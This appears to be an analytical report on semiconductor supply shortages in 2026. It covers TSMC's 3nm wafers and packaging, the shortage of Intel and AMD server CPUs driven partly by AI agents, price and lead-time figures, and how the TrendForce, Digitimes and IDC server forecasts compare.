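The CoWoS shortage spread to these materials because every CoWoS module needs a substrate somewhat larger than its interposer. If TSMC packages 60% more interposer area, substrate makers have to supply roughly 60% more area, and cloth makers have to keep up. EMIB does not avoid the problem, since it also needs large substrates.

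There is less evidence for shortages of packaging materials than for a shortage of wafers. TrendForce lists T-glass and substrates among the parts that NVIDIA reserved early, but gives no figures for supply or price. Zeng reports that rising costs for substrates and other packaging materials led packaging companies to renegotiate prices with their customers. In October, an analyst on TSMC's earnings call still listed HBM, packaging, lasers for data center networks and ABF, the insulating film in these substrates, as possible limits on AI supply. These reports suggest that the supply of materials was tight, but they don't show how many accelerators this delayed.

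### TSMC's expansion and the forecast for 2027

TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a chip generation once it reaches the planned level. In April it made an exception for 3nm and announced three new plants. By October it had added a fourth to the plan and moved one to an earlier date, according to 华尔街见闻.

| 3nm plant | Start of volume production, as given in April | As given in October |
|---|---|---|
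| New plant in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 | First half of 2027 |
| Second plant in Arizona | Second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Second plant in Japan | 2028 | 2028 |
| Additional plant in Tainan | Not announced | First half of 2028 |

These dates mark the start of production. Wei said in April that a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, so even the first plant on the list may not reach it before 2028.

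Until then, TSMC has to get more from its existing factories. It is converting 5nm equipment to 3nm and using spare capacity on its 7nm and 5nm lines for some 3nm work. Chiam and colleagues expected these measures to push 3nm lines past 100% of their official capacity in the second half of 2026. TrendForce forecast that global 3nm capacity would exceed 5nm and 4nm capacity combined by the end of 2026. Part of that change comes from conversion, which reduces the older generation's capacity.

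TSMC also increased its 2026 budget for plants and equipment, which was close to $56 billion in April. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported that by October the budget was $60–64 billion, and that TSMC left it unchanged even as it raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth to 44%. In April it had forecast growth of just over 30%.

TrendForce expected the severe shortage of packaging, including CoWoS and its rivals, to "ease slightly by 2027" as TSMC expanded and orders went elsewhere. But Chiam and colleagues argued in March that CoWoS was already easing and that wafers had become the main limit, since TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for chips it could not make. TSMC's own remarks count against packaging having eased by then, since Wei called it "very tight" in April and Chen still reported a shortage in September.

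The outlook for wafers has worsened. On 15 October TSMC said that, by its own assessment, demand exceeded supply even after it had checked customers' finances and the power available to their data centers. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reported that the company expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, gave a more cautious account of the same call, in which Wei said the gap was still large and he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders. The two accounts disagree about whether the gap will widen, but neither gives any reason to expect supply to meet demand in 2027.

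TSMC's view of demand is more credible than a forecast alone because the company is spending a record amount on plants that would lose money if the orders disappeared. However, it benefits when investors believe that demand will last, and its customers may be asking for more than they need.

Even if TrendForce's forecast for packaging comes true in 2027, accelerators could therefore remain almost as hard to get. TSMC and its rivals can add packaging lines faster than TSMC can build 3nm plants, and if wafers remain scarce, some of those lines will not have enough chips to package.

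## The shortage of Intel and AMD processors

CPUs also became scarce in early 2026, after three years in which most concern about AI hardware had been about accelerators. Intel ran short because its own factories could not make enough chips, and AMD because it had to compete for wafers at TSMC. Both companies make x86 CPUs, which share a set of basic instructions that most PC and server software relies on. The bank UBS estimated that Intel had about 60% of the server CPU market in 2025 and AMD more than 20%.

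### Reports from January to April 2026

On 22 January, Intel (2026) told investors that it had used up its reserve of finished chips and that its supply would be tightest in the first quarter.

On 6 February, Reuters reported that Intel and AMD had warned customers in China of long waits (carried by RTÉ as *Intel, AMD notify customers in China of lengthy waits for CPUs*). Intel was rationing its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server CPUs, and some deliveries were taking up to six months. Waits for some AMD products had reached 8–10 weeks. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, but Intel confirmed in a statement that it expected its inventory to hit a low in the first quarter.

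Nikkei Asia reported in March that the shortage had spread to PCs. Intel and AMD had told clients they would raise prices on all CPUs, Intel from March and AMD from April, according to PC Gamer's *CPU shortage is getting more serious day by day*. The average increase was 10–15%, and typical waits had grown from one or two weeks to 8–12 weeks. Jose Liao, a general manager at Asus, told Nikkei that the supply gap was widening. Willetts (2026), in *Intel and AMD gaming CPU prices are reportedly going up*, adds that an executive at an unnamed gaming PC company expected far fewer chips in the second quarter than in the first.

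On 26 March, Digitimes reported waits of up to six months for certain Lenovo data center products. Lenovo's executives blamed the surge in orders of GPU servers, which also need CPUs. In a mid-April report on servers, TrendForce put CPU lead times at nearly a year.

On 22 April, TrendForce's *Server CPU Prices Up as Much as 20% Since March* (2026) reported new price figures from Commercial Times, which got them from companies that assemble computers for other brands. Most other articles that spring repeated the Reuters, Nikkei or Commercial Times figures, so they add little independent confirmation.

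### Why AI agents need more CPU work than chatbots

When someone asks a chatbot a question, a CPU converts it into tokens (the small units a model processes), passes them to the GPU and turns the result back into text. The business news site Quartz estimates that the GPU does perhaps 90% of the work.

An agent uses the model in the same way but also acts on the answers. If a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a program, for example, the model, running on accelerators, might first write a command to search the code. A CPU runs the search and sends the results back to the model, which proposes a change. The CPU then edits the file, builds the program and runs its tests. If a test fails, the cycle starts again. Other agents use CPUs to query databases, call outside services or coordinate dozens of smaller tasks.

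Suppose a chatbot's answer takes nine seconds of GPU time and one second of CPU time. An agent might go through 20 cycles, each with three seconds of running the model on the GPU and six seconds of searching and testing on the CPU, for a total of 60 seconds of GPU time and 120 seconds of CPU time. The agent would use two seconds of CPU time for each second of GPU time, 18 times the chatbot's ratio. A data center would not need 18 times as many CPUs, however, because one CPU can run many agents' tasks at once on its separate cores, and one GPU can serve many users.

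Data center owners also have a financial reason to buy plenty of CPUs. An accelerator costs far more than a CPU, so leaving it idle while a CPU finishes a slow test or search wastes expensive equipment.

### How many CPUs 72 accelerators need

Executives at both companies describe the change in terms of the ratio of CPUs to GPUs. In Intel's *INTC Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 23 April, chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said the ratio used to be one to eight, was now one to four and could reach parity "or even better". On the same call, finance chief David Zinsner put the ratio at seven or eight GPUs per CPU for training and three or four for inference (running a trained model), and said that systems of many agents might need more CPUs than GPUs. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, gave similar figures in May but said the ratio was "very hard to call exactly".

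The table applies these ratios to a system of 72 accelerators, the number in one of NVIDIA's large racks.

| CPUs to accelerators | CPUs for 72 accelerators | Where the ratio comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 9 | Tan's figure for the past; Zinsner's for training |
| 1 to 4 | 18 | Tan's figure for April 2026; within Zinsner's range for inference |
| 1 to 2 | 36 | NVIDIA's GB300 and Vera Rubin racks |
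| 1 to 1 | 72 | Tan's, Zinsner's and Su's possible future with many agents |

Going from one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every GPU would multiply the number of CPUs by eight. But NVIDIA's racks already have one CPU for every two GPUs, so their buyers would only have to double the number. The 36 CPUs in each rack are NVIDIA's own, so Intel and AMD can compete only for the additional ones.

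Those additional CPUs can go into separate racks. Kovar (2026) reports in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that AMD has designed an all-CPU rack called Helion, which holds 144 of its new Venice processors. One Helion rack beside two racks of 72 accelerators each would provide one CPU per accelerator, not counting the CPUs inside the accelerator racks.

Chip counts are a crude measure, though, because CPUs differ greatly in capacity. The Helion rack can run nearly 74,000 threads (streams of instructions) at once, or about 512 per processor. One of these processors can replace several older ones, so a data center can add a lot of CPU capacity while its ratio barely changes.

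Intel and AMD sell CPUs and were addressing investors, so they benefit if people believe the ratio is rising. Intel has the stronger motive because it sells few accelerators. AMD sells both, but Su said agents' CPU work was "largely additive" to spending on accelerators, which would help both of its businesses. That may be too optimistic for data centers with a fixed power supply, because Su also said that CPUs would take a larger share of each gigawatt, which would leave less for accelerators.

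Evidence from one buyer is more mixed. In October, a senior executive at an American company that builds Intel systems said its business customers were not yet building data centers for agents that need one CPU per GPU (Martin, 2026, *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand*). The executive still expected these customers to need more CPUs as they ran more AI models themselves. Sales figures show that demand for server CPUs rose sharply in 2026, but not how many of those CPUs work alongside accelerators.

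### Why Intel could not make enough

Intel did not expect customers to want so many CPUs. According to Quartz, Zinsner said in January that six months earlier every major cloud customer had signaled that it needed more powerful CPUs, but not necessarily more of them. Orders then rose through the second half of 2025. Intel filled them partly from stock until the stock ran out, and then ran its factories "hand to mouth".

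Older production lines were the first to run short. In October 2025, Zinsner acknowledged that Intel lacked the capacity on two older manufacturing processes, Intel 10 and Intel 7, to supply both PC and server customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *CPU requirements for AI workloads are multiplying* (2026). The fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons that Reuters found in particularly short supply use Intel 7.

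Intel responded by giving server chips more of its own wafers and buying more wafers from outside foundries for PC chips. The shift began in the third quarter of 2025, but the additional server wafers were not due out of the factory until late in the first quarter of 2026. Buying more outside wafers also made Intel's PC business more dependent on TSMC, so the causes of Intel's and AMD's shortages overlap somewhat.

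Low yields also held back output. Tan said in January that yields matched Intel's internal plans but were "still below where I want them to be". By April they had improved, and Intel was starting more wafers on all three of its main process generations. Intel beat its first-quarter revenue forecast partly by selling old or lower-grade chips that it had shelved, which it could not count on doing again.

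Much of the good news concerned 18A, Intel's newest manufacturing process, which it uses mainly for PC chips. Output on 18A rose by more than 50% in the second quarter. Intel's main current server CPU, the Xeon 6, uses the older Intel 3 process, and in October Tan still listed Intel 3's yield and slow production among the reasons for the server shortage. Better 18A yields therefore help server customers less than the headlines suggested.

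In January, Intel expected its 2026 capital spending to be flat or slightly lower than in 2025. In April it raised its forecast to flat, with about 25% more spending on equipment and less on buildings. By July, Intel (2026) expected to spend more than $20 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027. Most of that equipment will arrive too late to affect supply in 2026.

TrendForce, citing Commercial Times, interpreted Intel's $14.2 billion repurchase of a 49% stake in Fab 34, its Irish factory, as a way to secure CPU capacity. Intel presented the purchase to investors as a way to keep all of the plant's profits. The purchase didn't add any machines, so its direct effect on supply was probably small.

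### Why AMD needed more wafers from TSMC

AMD has no production lines of its own to shift from PC chips to server chips. It has to get more wafers from TSMC, which was giving priority to AI chips. AMD also needs TSMC's wafers and packaging for its Instinct accelerators, so its two fastest-growing products compete for some of the same supplies.

In February, AMD told Reuters it was confident it could meet demand worldwide. In May, AMD (2026) described its supply chain as tight and said it was working with suppliers to "meaningfully increase" its wafer and packaging capacity. It was also selling large numbers of its previous-generation server CPUs, Genoa, alongside the newer Turin. This gave customers another option when the newest chips were scarce.

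Venice, the next generation, uses TSMC's 2nm technology and began shipping in the third quarter. As customers move to it, AMD will need fewer 3nm wafers for server CPUs, but it will have to compete with phone makers for 2nm wafers. In November an analyst asked Su whether demand would exceed supply if AMD could get more parts. Su described AMD's planning with customers and suppliers but gave no estimate of unmet demand.

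AMD's shortage seems to have been milder than Intel's. Its reported waits were shorter, and its server revenue grew faster throughout the year.

### Early buying, Windows 10 and replacement servers

Rising memory prices, as well as AI agents, added to the demand for CPUs. A distributor of CPUs and memory told Reuters that customers in China had bought CPUs sooner than planned when memory prices began rising in late 2025. They wanted to buy memory for their servers before it became more expensive, and needed CPUs to go with it.

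Early buying probably made the first-quarter shortage worse, but it can't explain why the shortage lasted. It brings demand forward, so if it had been the main cause, orders for server CPUs should have dropped by the middle of the year, once customers had what they needed. Instead, Intel raised its forecast for server CPU demand in both April and July, and was still short of supply in October.

Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 in October 2025, which also contributed to the shortage. Quartz reports that many people who replaced their PCs chose cheaper models with older Intel chips, which created unexpected demand for processors that Intel had been winding down. The effect on the supply of server processors was probably indirect, since some of these PC chips used the same scarce production lines as older Xeons.

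Intel also attributed some demand to companies replacing old servers with more power-efficient ones. Su expected sales of CPUs for general computing to grow by a low double-digit percentage a year, so the market would have grown even without agents.

### Price rises by company and product

The figures in the table overlap, so adding them would overstate the increase. For example, the Commercial Times figures for PC and server CPUs probably include the increases that Nikkei reported in March.

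| Product | Date | Price change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel server CPUs in China | By early February 2026 | Generally more than 10% | Reuters |
| Intel CPUs | March | About 10% | Nikkei Asia and other reports |
| AMD CPUs | Late March to early April | Up to 15% | Nikkei Asia |
| PC CPUs, all makers | March to 22 April | 5–10% | Commercial Times |
| Server CPUs, all makers | March to 22 April | 10–20% | Commercial Times |
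| AMD server CPUs | Second and third quarters | 16–17% in total, planned | Commercial Times |
| Intel CPUs | Second half | 8–10%, expected | Commercial Times |

The separate figures for Intel and AMD in March and April come from Outlook Respawn's *AMD CPU Prices Rise Up to 15% Amid AI-Driven Supply Crunch* (2026). Commercial Times dated Intel's increase for PC chips to March and its increase for server chips to 1 April. AMD's planned total is equivalent to two increases of about 8% each (1.08 × 1.08 = 1.17). The last two rows show a plan and a market expectation from April rather than increases that took effect.

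Processor prices rose modestly compared with memory contract prices, which roughly tripled in the first half of the year. A server CPU that cost $5,000 before the shortage would have cost $5,500–$6,000 in late April. Intel and AMD told investors that most of their growth came from selling more chips, and that the price increases helped cover their rising costs.

Intel's price increases soon seem to have raised its profit margins. The operating margin of its data center division rose from 31% in the first quarter to 40% in the second. Some of this came from higher volume and better yields, and some from customers choosing newer chips with more cores, which sell for more. But Intel also credited its price increases for the improvement in its company-wide gross margin.

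Competition between Intel and AMD probably limited the price increases. A customer who thinks Intel is charging too much can often switch to AMD without rewriting any software, since both make x86 chips. Su said AMD was thinking about the long term and wanted above all to ship more units.

### Reconciling the reported lead times

| Lead time | What it refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 weeks | Average before the shortage | Nikkei Asia |
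| 8–10 weeks | Some AMD products in China | Reuters, February |
| 8–12 weeks | Average in early 2026 | Nikkei Asia, March |
| Up to six months | Older Intel Xeons in China; some Lenovo data center products | Reuters, February; Digitimes, March |
| Nearly a year | CPUs for servers | TrendForce, 15 April |

Most of these figures can be true at once, because some are averages and others describe the worst cases. If a fifth of orders take 26 weeks and the rest take six, the average wait is ten weeks, in the middle of Nikkei's range:

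(0.2 × 26) + (0.8 × 6) = 10

*CPU prices jump 20% since March as Intel and AMD eye further increases* (Kundu, 2026) gives lead times of six months for Intel and 8–12 weeks for AMD. These figures probably combine Nikkei's and Reuters's, since Nikkei gave 8–12 weeks as an average for CPUs in general and Reuters gave 8–10 weeks for AMD.

TrendForce's figure of nearly a year is about twice the longest wait that Reuters or Digitimes reported. TrendForce may have been describing new orders for the scarcest server models, from buyers who had not reserved any supply. The figure should not be quoted as a typical wait.

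Wait times also depended on the buyer. The executive who spoke to Martin in October had not seen the shortage Intel described, and suspected that server makers such as Dell and Supermicro had secured enough CPUs for ordinary business customers. Cloud providers were asking for all the CPUs Intel had.

### What Intel and AMD told investors in April and May

Intel reported first-quarter revenue of $13.6 billion, $1.4 billion above the middle of its forecast. Data center revenue rose 22% from a year earlier to $5.1 billion, and Intel said it would have sold meaningfully more overall with better supply.

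On the April call, the UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri asked how much revenue Intel was losing to the shortage, and whether its second-quarter revenue would be 10% higher without it. Zinsner declined to give a number but said "it starts with a 'b'", meaning at least a billion dollars. Intel expected revenue of about $14.3 billion that quarter, so the shortfall was at least about 7%. Arcuri's 10% would be about $1.4 billion.

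Intel's second-quarter revenue was $16.1 billion, $1.8 billion above the middle of its forecast. The extra revenue was more than the minimum shortfall of $1 billion implied by Zinsner's remark, yet Intel said in July that demand for server CPUs still far exceeded supply. Either the original shortfall was well over $1 billion or demand had grown since.

Intel also announced long-term supply agreements, including one with Google. Zinsner said most such agreements set volumes and prices for three to five years. As with memory, these contracts give large customers a more secure supply and leave fewer processors for buyers without contracts.

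AMD reported in May that server CPU revenue had grown by more than 50% in the first quarter, and forecast growth of more than 70% in the second. It also doubled its forecast for the whole server CPU market in 2030, from about $60 billion to more than $120 billion. The old forecast assumed growth of about 18% a year, and the new one more than 35%. Both imply a market of about $26–27 billion in 2025:

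60 / 1.18⁵ = 26 and 120 / 1.35⁵ = 27

AMD expects the market to grow about 4.5-fold in five years instead of 2.3-fold. Su said the largest part of the growth would come from CPUs for AI agents. AMD based the forecast partly on customers' long-term plans. These are better evidence than a general trend, but they may be inflated, as memory orders may be.

### Supply and market shares in late 2026

By autumn, server CPUs were still in short supply, but demand for PC chips had weakened. The table shows the revenue of Intel's two main divisions. The third-quarter figures come from Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026).

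| Quarter | PC division | Data center division |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $8.2 billion | $4.7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $7.7 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $8.9 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $8.1 billion | $7.3 billion |

Intel's data center revenue grew by 55% in nine months and was 78% higher than a year earlier. Intel expected its PC revenue to fall by another 20% in the fourth quarter, to about $6.5 billion, because expensive memory was discouraging people from buying PCs. The data center division could then overtake the PC division in revenue.

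Even so, Tan said on 29 October that he was "disappointed" that Intel could not meet demand. He blamed the problems with Intel 3 and an industry-wide shortage of substrates. Intel joins the parts of its latest Xeons with EMIB, which needs large substrates, so the shortage had come to limit the supply of CPUs as well as accelerators. Earlier that month, an explosion at an Intel factory in Israel had killed two workers and shut the plant, which would reduce shipments of older server CPUs in the fourth quarter.

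Weak PC sales may eventually free some capacity for server chips. But Intel can move wafers between PC and server chips only where both use the same production lines, and its experience in 2025 suggests the extra server chips would take about two quarters to appear.

AMD increased its supply faster. Its cloud and business server sales both more than doubled in the third quarter from a year earlier, exceeding its forecast of more than 80% growth. Jon Peddie Research's *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (2026) reports that the industry shipped 8.13 million server CPUs, more than in the previous quarter, while PC chip shipments fell 6.5% from a year earlier.

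AMD gained market share for most of the year. In the second quarter, Intel's share of all x86 CPUs fell below 70% for the first time since 1995, according to Mercury Research figures cited in *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (Martin, 2026). In the third quarter, Intel made its first overall gain since 2025, helped by desktop PCs, but AMD's share of server processors still rose, to 35.5% (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market*).

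The 35.5% is not directly comparable with UBS's estimate of more than 20% for 2025, because UBS's figures leave up to 20% of the market for makers other than Intel and AMD, while Lilly's article covers only x86 chips. If AMD had 20% of the market and Intel 60%, AMD's share of x86 would have been 25%. That suggests AMD gained substantially, though some of the difference may reflect differences in the two firms' methods.

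### Arm-based CPUs from NVIDIA, Amazon and Google

Buyers can also buy CPUs that use a different instruction set, which the British company Arm licenses to chip designers. Amazon's Graviton and Google's Axion are Arm-based server CPUs, as are the CPUs in NVIDIA's large racks. Software for x86 usually needs recompiling and testing before it runs well on Arm. Cloud providers can do this more easily than most companies because they control much of their own software.

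NVIDIA is also selling CPUs for work that doesn't need a GPU. Quartz reports that Meta already uses them at scale in its data centers, and that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects the company to become a major CPU producer. These CPUs threaten Intel and AMD more than the ones inside NVIDIA's racks do, because they compete directly for use in general servers.

So far, though, Arm has supplemented x86 at the large cloud providers. Google signed its long-term agreement with Intel even though it has Axion, and NVIDIA chose the Xeon 6 for the DGX Rubin NVL8, one of its smaller systems. Su said that cloud providers that design their own CPUs still buy many from other companies, because different chips suit different kinds of work. Su has an obvious interest in saying so, but Google's and NVIDIA's purchases support her claim.

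Arm-based CPUs do little to relieve the shortage of wafers, because NVIDIA, Amazon and Google also rely on foundries to make them. NVIDIA's Vera CPU, for example, competes with accelerators for 3nm wafers. A cloud provider that replaces an AMD processor with an Arm-based one may get its server sooner, but the new chip still needs a foundry's wafers. Replacing an Intel Xeon with an Arm-based CPU adds to the demand on TSMC, because Intel makes most of its Xeons in its own factories.

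## TrendForce's cut to its 2026 server forecast

In 2026 server makers ran short of CPUs and of much cheaper chips. On 15 April, TrendForce cut its forecast for growth in worldwide server shipments that year from nearly 20% to about 13%. It said demand for general servers was steady, but makers could not get enough circuit boards, CPUs, power chips and management controllers to meet it.

TrendForce still expected AI server shipments to grow by about 28%. Its only change to the AI server forecast was to lower the share built around ASICs from nearly 28% to around 27%, because Meta and Amazon needed time to test and tune their own chips. Six days earlier, TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) had forecast more than two million AI servers for the year and noted that delays to Meta's chip were raising demand for GPUs.

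### Where the cut fell

TrendForce gave no growth rate for general servers, but its other figures allow an estimate. TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025), published in October 2025, put AI servers at 17% of all shipments in 2026. If the industry shipped 100 servers in 2025 and 113 in 2026, AI servers would make up 19.2 of the 113. Since they grew by 28%, there would have been 15 of them in 2025:

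(0.17 × 113) / 1.28 = 15.0

The other 85 would have been general servers.

| | 2025 | 2026, earlier forecast | 2026, April forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers | 15.0 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| General servers | 85.0 | 100.8 | 93.8 |
| All servers | 100 | 120 | 113 |
| Growth in general servers | | 19% | 10% |

The whole cut falls on general servers. Makers would ship about 7% fewer of them than TrendForce had expected.

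This estimate treats "nearly 20%" as exactly 20% and assumes the earlier forecast also put AI server growth at 28%. It also uses a share that TrendForce calculated in autumn 2025, when it expected the whole market to grow much more slowly.

Research firms also disagree about what counts as an AI server. Digitimes puts high-end AI servers, meaning those with HBM, at 2.37 million, or just over 15% of 2026 shipments, according to Newtalk's *2026年全球AI伺服器出貨 研調估突破250萬台* (2026). Lee's *AI computing power propels tech sector to US$30 trillion* (2026) reports that Taiwan's Market Intelligence & Consulting Institute (MIC) expects 5.4 million AI servers among 18.6 million servers in 2027. MIC's growth rates imply an AI share of about 28% in 2026, so it must use a much broader definition than Digitimes.

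The choice of definition hardly affects the result. If AI servers made up 10% of shipments in 2025, growth in general servers would fall from 19% to 11%. If they made up 25%, it would fall from 17% to 8%.

### How a cheap chip can hold up a server

A server can't ship until all its parts arrive, even the cheapest. General servers sold for nearly $13,000 on average in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026), an IDC release. A missing chip that costs a few dollars can therefore delay a sale worth thousands of times as much.

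Server makers can't easily switch to another chip. They lay out a server's circuit board around a particular power chip and adapt software to a particular management controller. Changing either chip usually means testing the server again.

The table applies TrendForce's lead times to an order placed on the day of the release. Lead times for controllers had already lengthened by then, while the increase for power chips was a forecast.

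| Part | Old lead time | New lead time | Delivery at the old lead time | Delivery at the new lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power chips | 21–26 weeks | 35–40 weeks | 9 September to 14 October | 16 December to 20 January 2027 |
| Management controllers | 11–16 weeks | 21–26 weeks | 1 July to 5 August | 9 September to 14 October |

At the old lead time, a server maker could have ordered power chips in April and used them that autumn, but at the new one the chips would arrive too late for almost any 2026 shipment. This helps explain how longer waits can lower a year's forecast even if no customer cancels an order. TrendForce expected the unmet demand to carry over into 2027.

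CPUs and circuit boards had even longer lead times, so more power chips alone would not have solved the problem. These cheap chips mattered most to makers that had already secured enough CPUs.

### Old production lines and the priority for AI

Many power chips are made on 8-inch (200-millimeter) wafers. Processors and memory use 12-inch wafers, which have more than twice the area. The power chips in short supply use a process called BCD, which combines three kinds of transistor on one chip: bipolar for precise analog circuits, CMOS for logic and DMOS for switching larger currents. Transistors that handle higher voltages can't shrink much, so these chips gain little from the newest technology. Old production lines whose machines are already paid for can make them cheaply.

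Low prices also give companies little reason to build more 8-inch lines, and some are closing them. Samsung plans to shut S7, one of its 8-inch factories in South Korea. TrendForce expected the closure to further tighten the supply of power chips for general servers. It did not say how much S7 produces, so it is unclear how much of the longer wait comes from the closure.

Management controllers use mature technology too, though TrendForce does not say they come from 8-inch lines. Foundries had limited capacity for them and prioritized urgent AI chips with higher margins.

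AI servers use much more power in the same space than general servers, so they need power chips that meet stricter requirements. Suppliers were giving these chips a growing share of their BCD capacity. As with memory, cloud providers can also outbid companies that sell general servers, because power chips are a tiny part of the cost of a rack of accelerators.

### How the forecast changed

TrendForce had been raising its 2026 server forecast before April. In November 2025, its *4Q25 Server Market Report* (2025) predicted growth of 9.3%. In January, *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026) raised this to 12.8%.

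| Date of forecast | Growth in all servers, 2026 | Growth in AI servers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | About 4% | More than 20% |
| 25 November 2025 | 9.3% | Not given |
| 20 January 2026 | 12.8% | More than 28% |
| Between January and April | Nearly 20% | Not given |
| 15 April | About 13% | About 28% |
| 4 June | Raised, no public figure | More than 28% |
| Early August | No public figure | Nearly 31% |

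The April cut brought the forecast back to where it had been in January. The higher figure lasted less than three months and was probably an estimate of what customers wanted to buy. In January, TrendForce expected cloud providers to replace general servers from the building boom of 2019–2021 and to add more for inference. On 8 January, TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* also warned that long lead times for parts such as circuit boards might limit how many servers customers could install.

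TrendForce raised the forecast again on 4 June, when its *Server Market Bulletin* cited strong demand for AI servers from cloud providers and other businesses. Two weeks later, the bulletin put growth for the year "well above initial estimates". On 9 July, TrendForce reported that cloud providers' spending was lifting shipments of both AI servers and servers overall. The bulletins' public summaries give no new percentage for all servers, and the 13% from April appears to be the last one TrendForce made public.

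AI servers alone could not have raised the total much. In August, TrendForce raised its forecast for growth in AI server shipments from 28% to nearly 31%, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). If AI servers made up 15% of shipments in 2025, that increase adds less than half a percentage point to total market growth. Either TrendForce's June forecast also included more general servers, or "initial estimates" refers to the much lower forecasts of autumn 2025.

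### Digitimes: shipments kept missing forecasts

Digitimes was still much more optimistic in early July. It expected server shipments to grow by more than 19% in 2026 and approach 20 million, according to *General-purpose server shipments surge, boosting Taiwanese connector makers* (Tu, 2026). Over the next four months, Digitimes reported two disappointing quarters.

In *Global server market, 2Q 2026*, Hsiao (2026) reports that server shipments rose 3.8% from the first quarter to the second, less than Digitimes had expected, and blames the shortfall on shortages of memory, CPUs and substrates. Large American cloud providers still bought 11.6% more servers than in the first quarter, while shipments by branded vendors such as Dell fell 5.6%. Cloud providers got more of the scarce parts, and ordinary companies were less willing to accept higher server prices. Weaker demand therefore caused part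 of the shortfall, a factor that TrendForce's April explanation did not include.

Hsiao expected shipments to grow by 2.8% in the third quarter and pass five million for the first time. They fell by 0.8% instead, according to Digitimes's *產銷調查：美系雲端Arm架構新機發力 4Q26全球伺服器將季增5.5%* (2026), which named the same three shortages. This time the large American cloud providers bought less too, by 1.3%.

Digitimes forecast fourth-quarter growth of 5.5% to 4.89 million servers, led by cloud providers' new Arm-based models (Lee and Li, *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth*, 2026). On 19 November, Digitimes attributed a cut in its fourth-quarter forecast to supply rather than demand (*美期中選舉、NVIDIA CEO更換對伺服器市場需求影響尚未顯現 4Q26出貨量下修仍為供給問題*, 2026).

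These figures give only a rough growth rate for 2026. Working backward from 4.89 million through the quarterly changes gives a total of about 18.7 million servers for the year. If "approaching 20 million" meant 19.5–20 million, the July forecast implies about 16.4–16.8 million servers in 2025, so growth in 2026 would be 11–14%.

But Digitimes seems to have revised its counts. Hsiao's August forecast implied at least 4.86 million servers in the second quarter, while the November figures imply about 4.67 million. If Digitimes lowered its 2025 total by the same proportion, growth in 2026 would be 16–19%. Its figures for high-end AI servers are also inconsistent, because 2.37 million is about 13% of 18.7 million, not more than 15%. Digitimes is therefore more useful as evidence that parts shortages persisted than as a check on TrendForce's 13% forecast.

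### IDC: a few more servers at much higher prices

IDC offers a cleaner comparison. On 9 October, IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) forecast that shipments would rise only about 12% in 2026, while revenue would rise 54% to $685.1 billion. (A table on the same page gives $701.6 billion, but nearly the same growth rate.) The average server would then bring in about 38% more revenue than in 2025:

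1.54 / 1.12 = 1.375

Customers were paying more for each server partly because they chose more powerful models and partly because memory and other components cost more.

| IDC figures for 2026, change from a year earlier | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, all servers | $122.6 billion (+30.4%) | $166.3 billion (+52.0%) |
| Revenue, x86 servers | $63.9 billion (−2.9%) | $91.9 billion (+16.1%) |
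| Shipments, all servers | Not given | +15.4% |
| Shipments, general servers | Not given | +16.7% |
| Shipments, GPU servers | Not given | −10.8% |
| Average price, general server | Not given | Nearly $13,000 (+33.5%) |
| Average price, GPU server | Not given | Nearly $170,200 (+43.6%) |

The first-quarter figures come from Seminara and Fernandez (2026), *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion*. They agreed with TrendForce that supply, not demand, was the main limit on growth. Server vendors told them about shortages of DRAM, NAND flash, CPUs and hard drives.

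TrendForce's estimates of cloud spending also suggest that much of the extra money went to higher prices. In January it expected the five largest North American cloud providers to raise capital spending by 40% in 2026. By August it expected growth of about 90% for a group of nine providers. The same five accounted for nearly 90% of that group's spending. Yet IDC's October forecast for the number of servers was slightly below TrendForce's January forecast.

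TrendForce expected CPU shipments to rise 31% in 2026, according to ServerNews' *TrendForce* (2026), a Russian news report. Server shipments grew much more slowly. The two rates can differ because some AI racks hold dozens of CPUs.

### How well the April forecast held up

TrendForce's April forecast of 13% was about one percentage point above IDC's forecast of 12%. If IDC is right, TrendForce did well for April and came much closer than Digitimes, which expected 19% in July. TrendForce may have become less accurate when it raised its forecast in June. These comparisons are provisional because the year's results could differ from IDC's forecast, and IDC's revenue forecast requires revenue to be 37% higher in the second half of the year than in the first.

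TrendForce's explanation is also fairly well supported, since Digitimes and IDC both named missing parts as the main limit. However, Stolarski and colleagues reported that buyers were securing components and finished servers earlier to guard against shortages and price rises. Some of the demand that TrendForce considered unmet in April may therefore have been for servers that customers did not need until later.

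The evidence on which servers ran short is less consistent. TrendForce's figures imply that general server shipments would grow about 10% for the year, but IDC found that they rose 16.7% in the second quarter. Shipments of all servers rose only 15.4% in IDC's count, so AI server shipments must have grown by less than 15.4%. TrendForce expected them to grow about twice that much for the year, and Digitimes expected 56% growth for high-end models.

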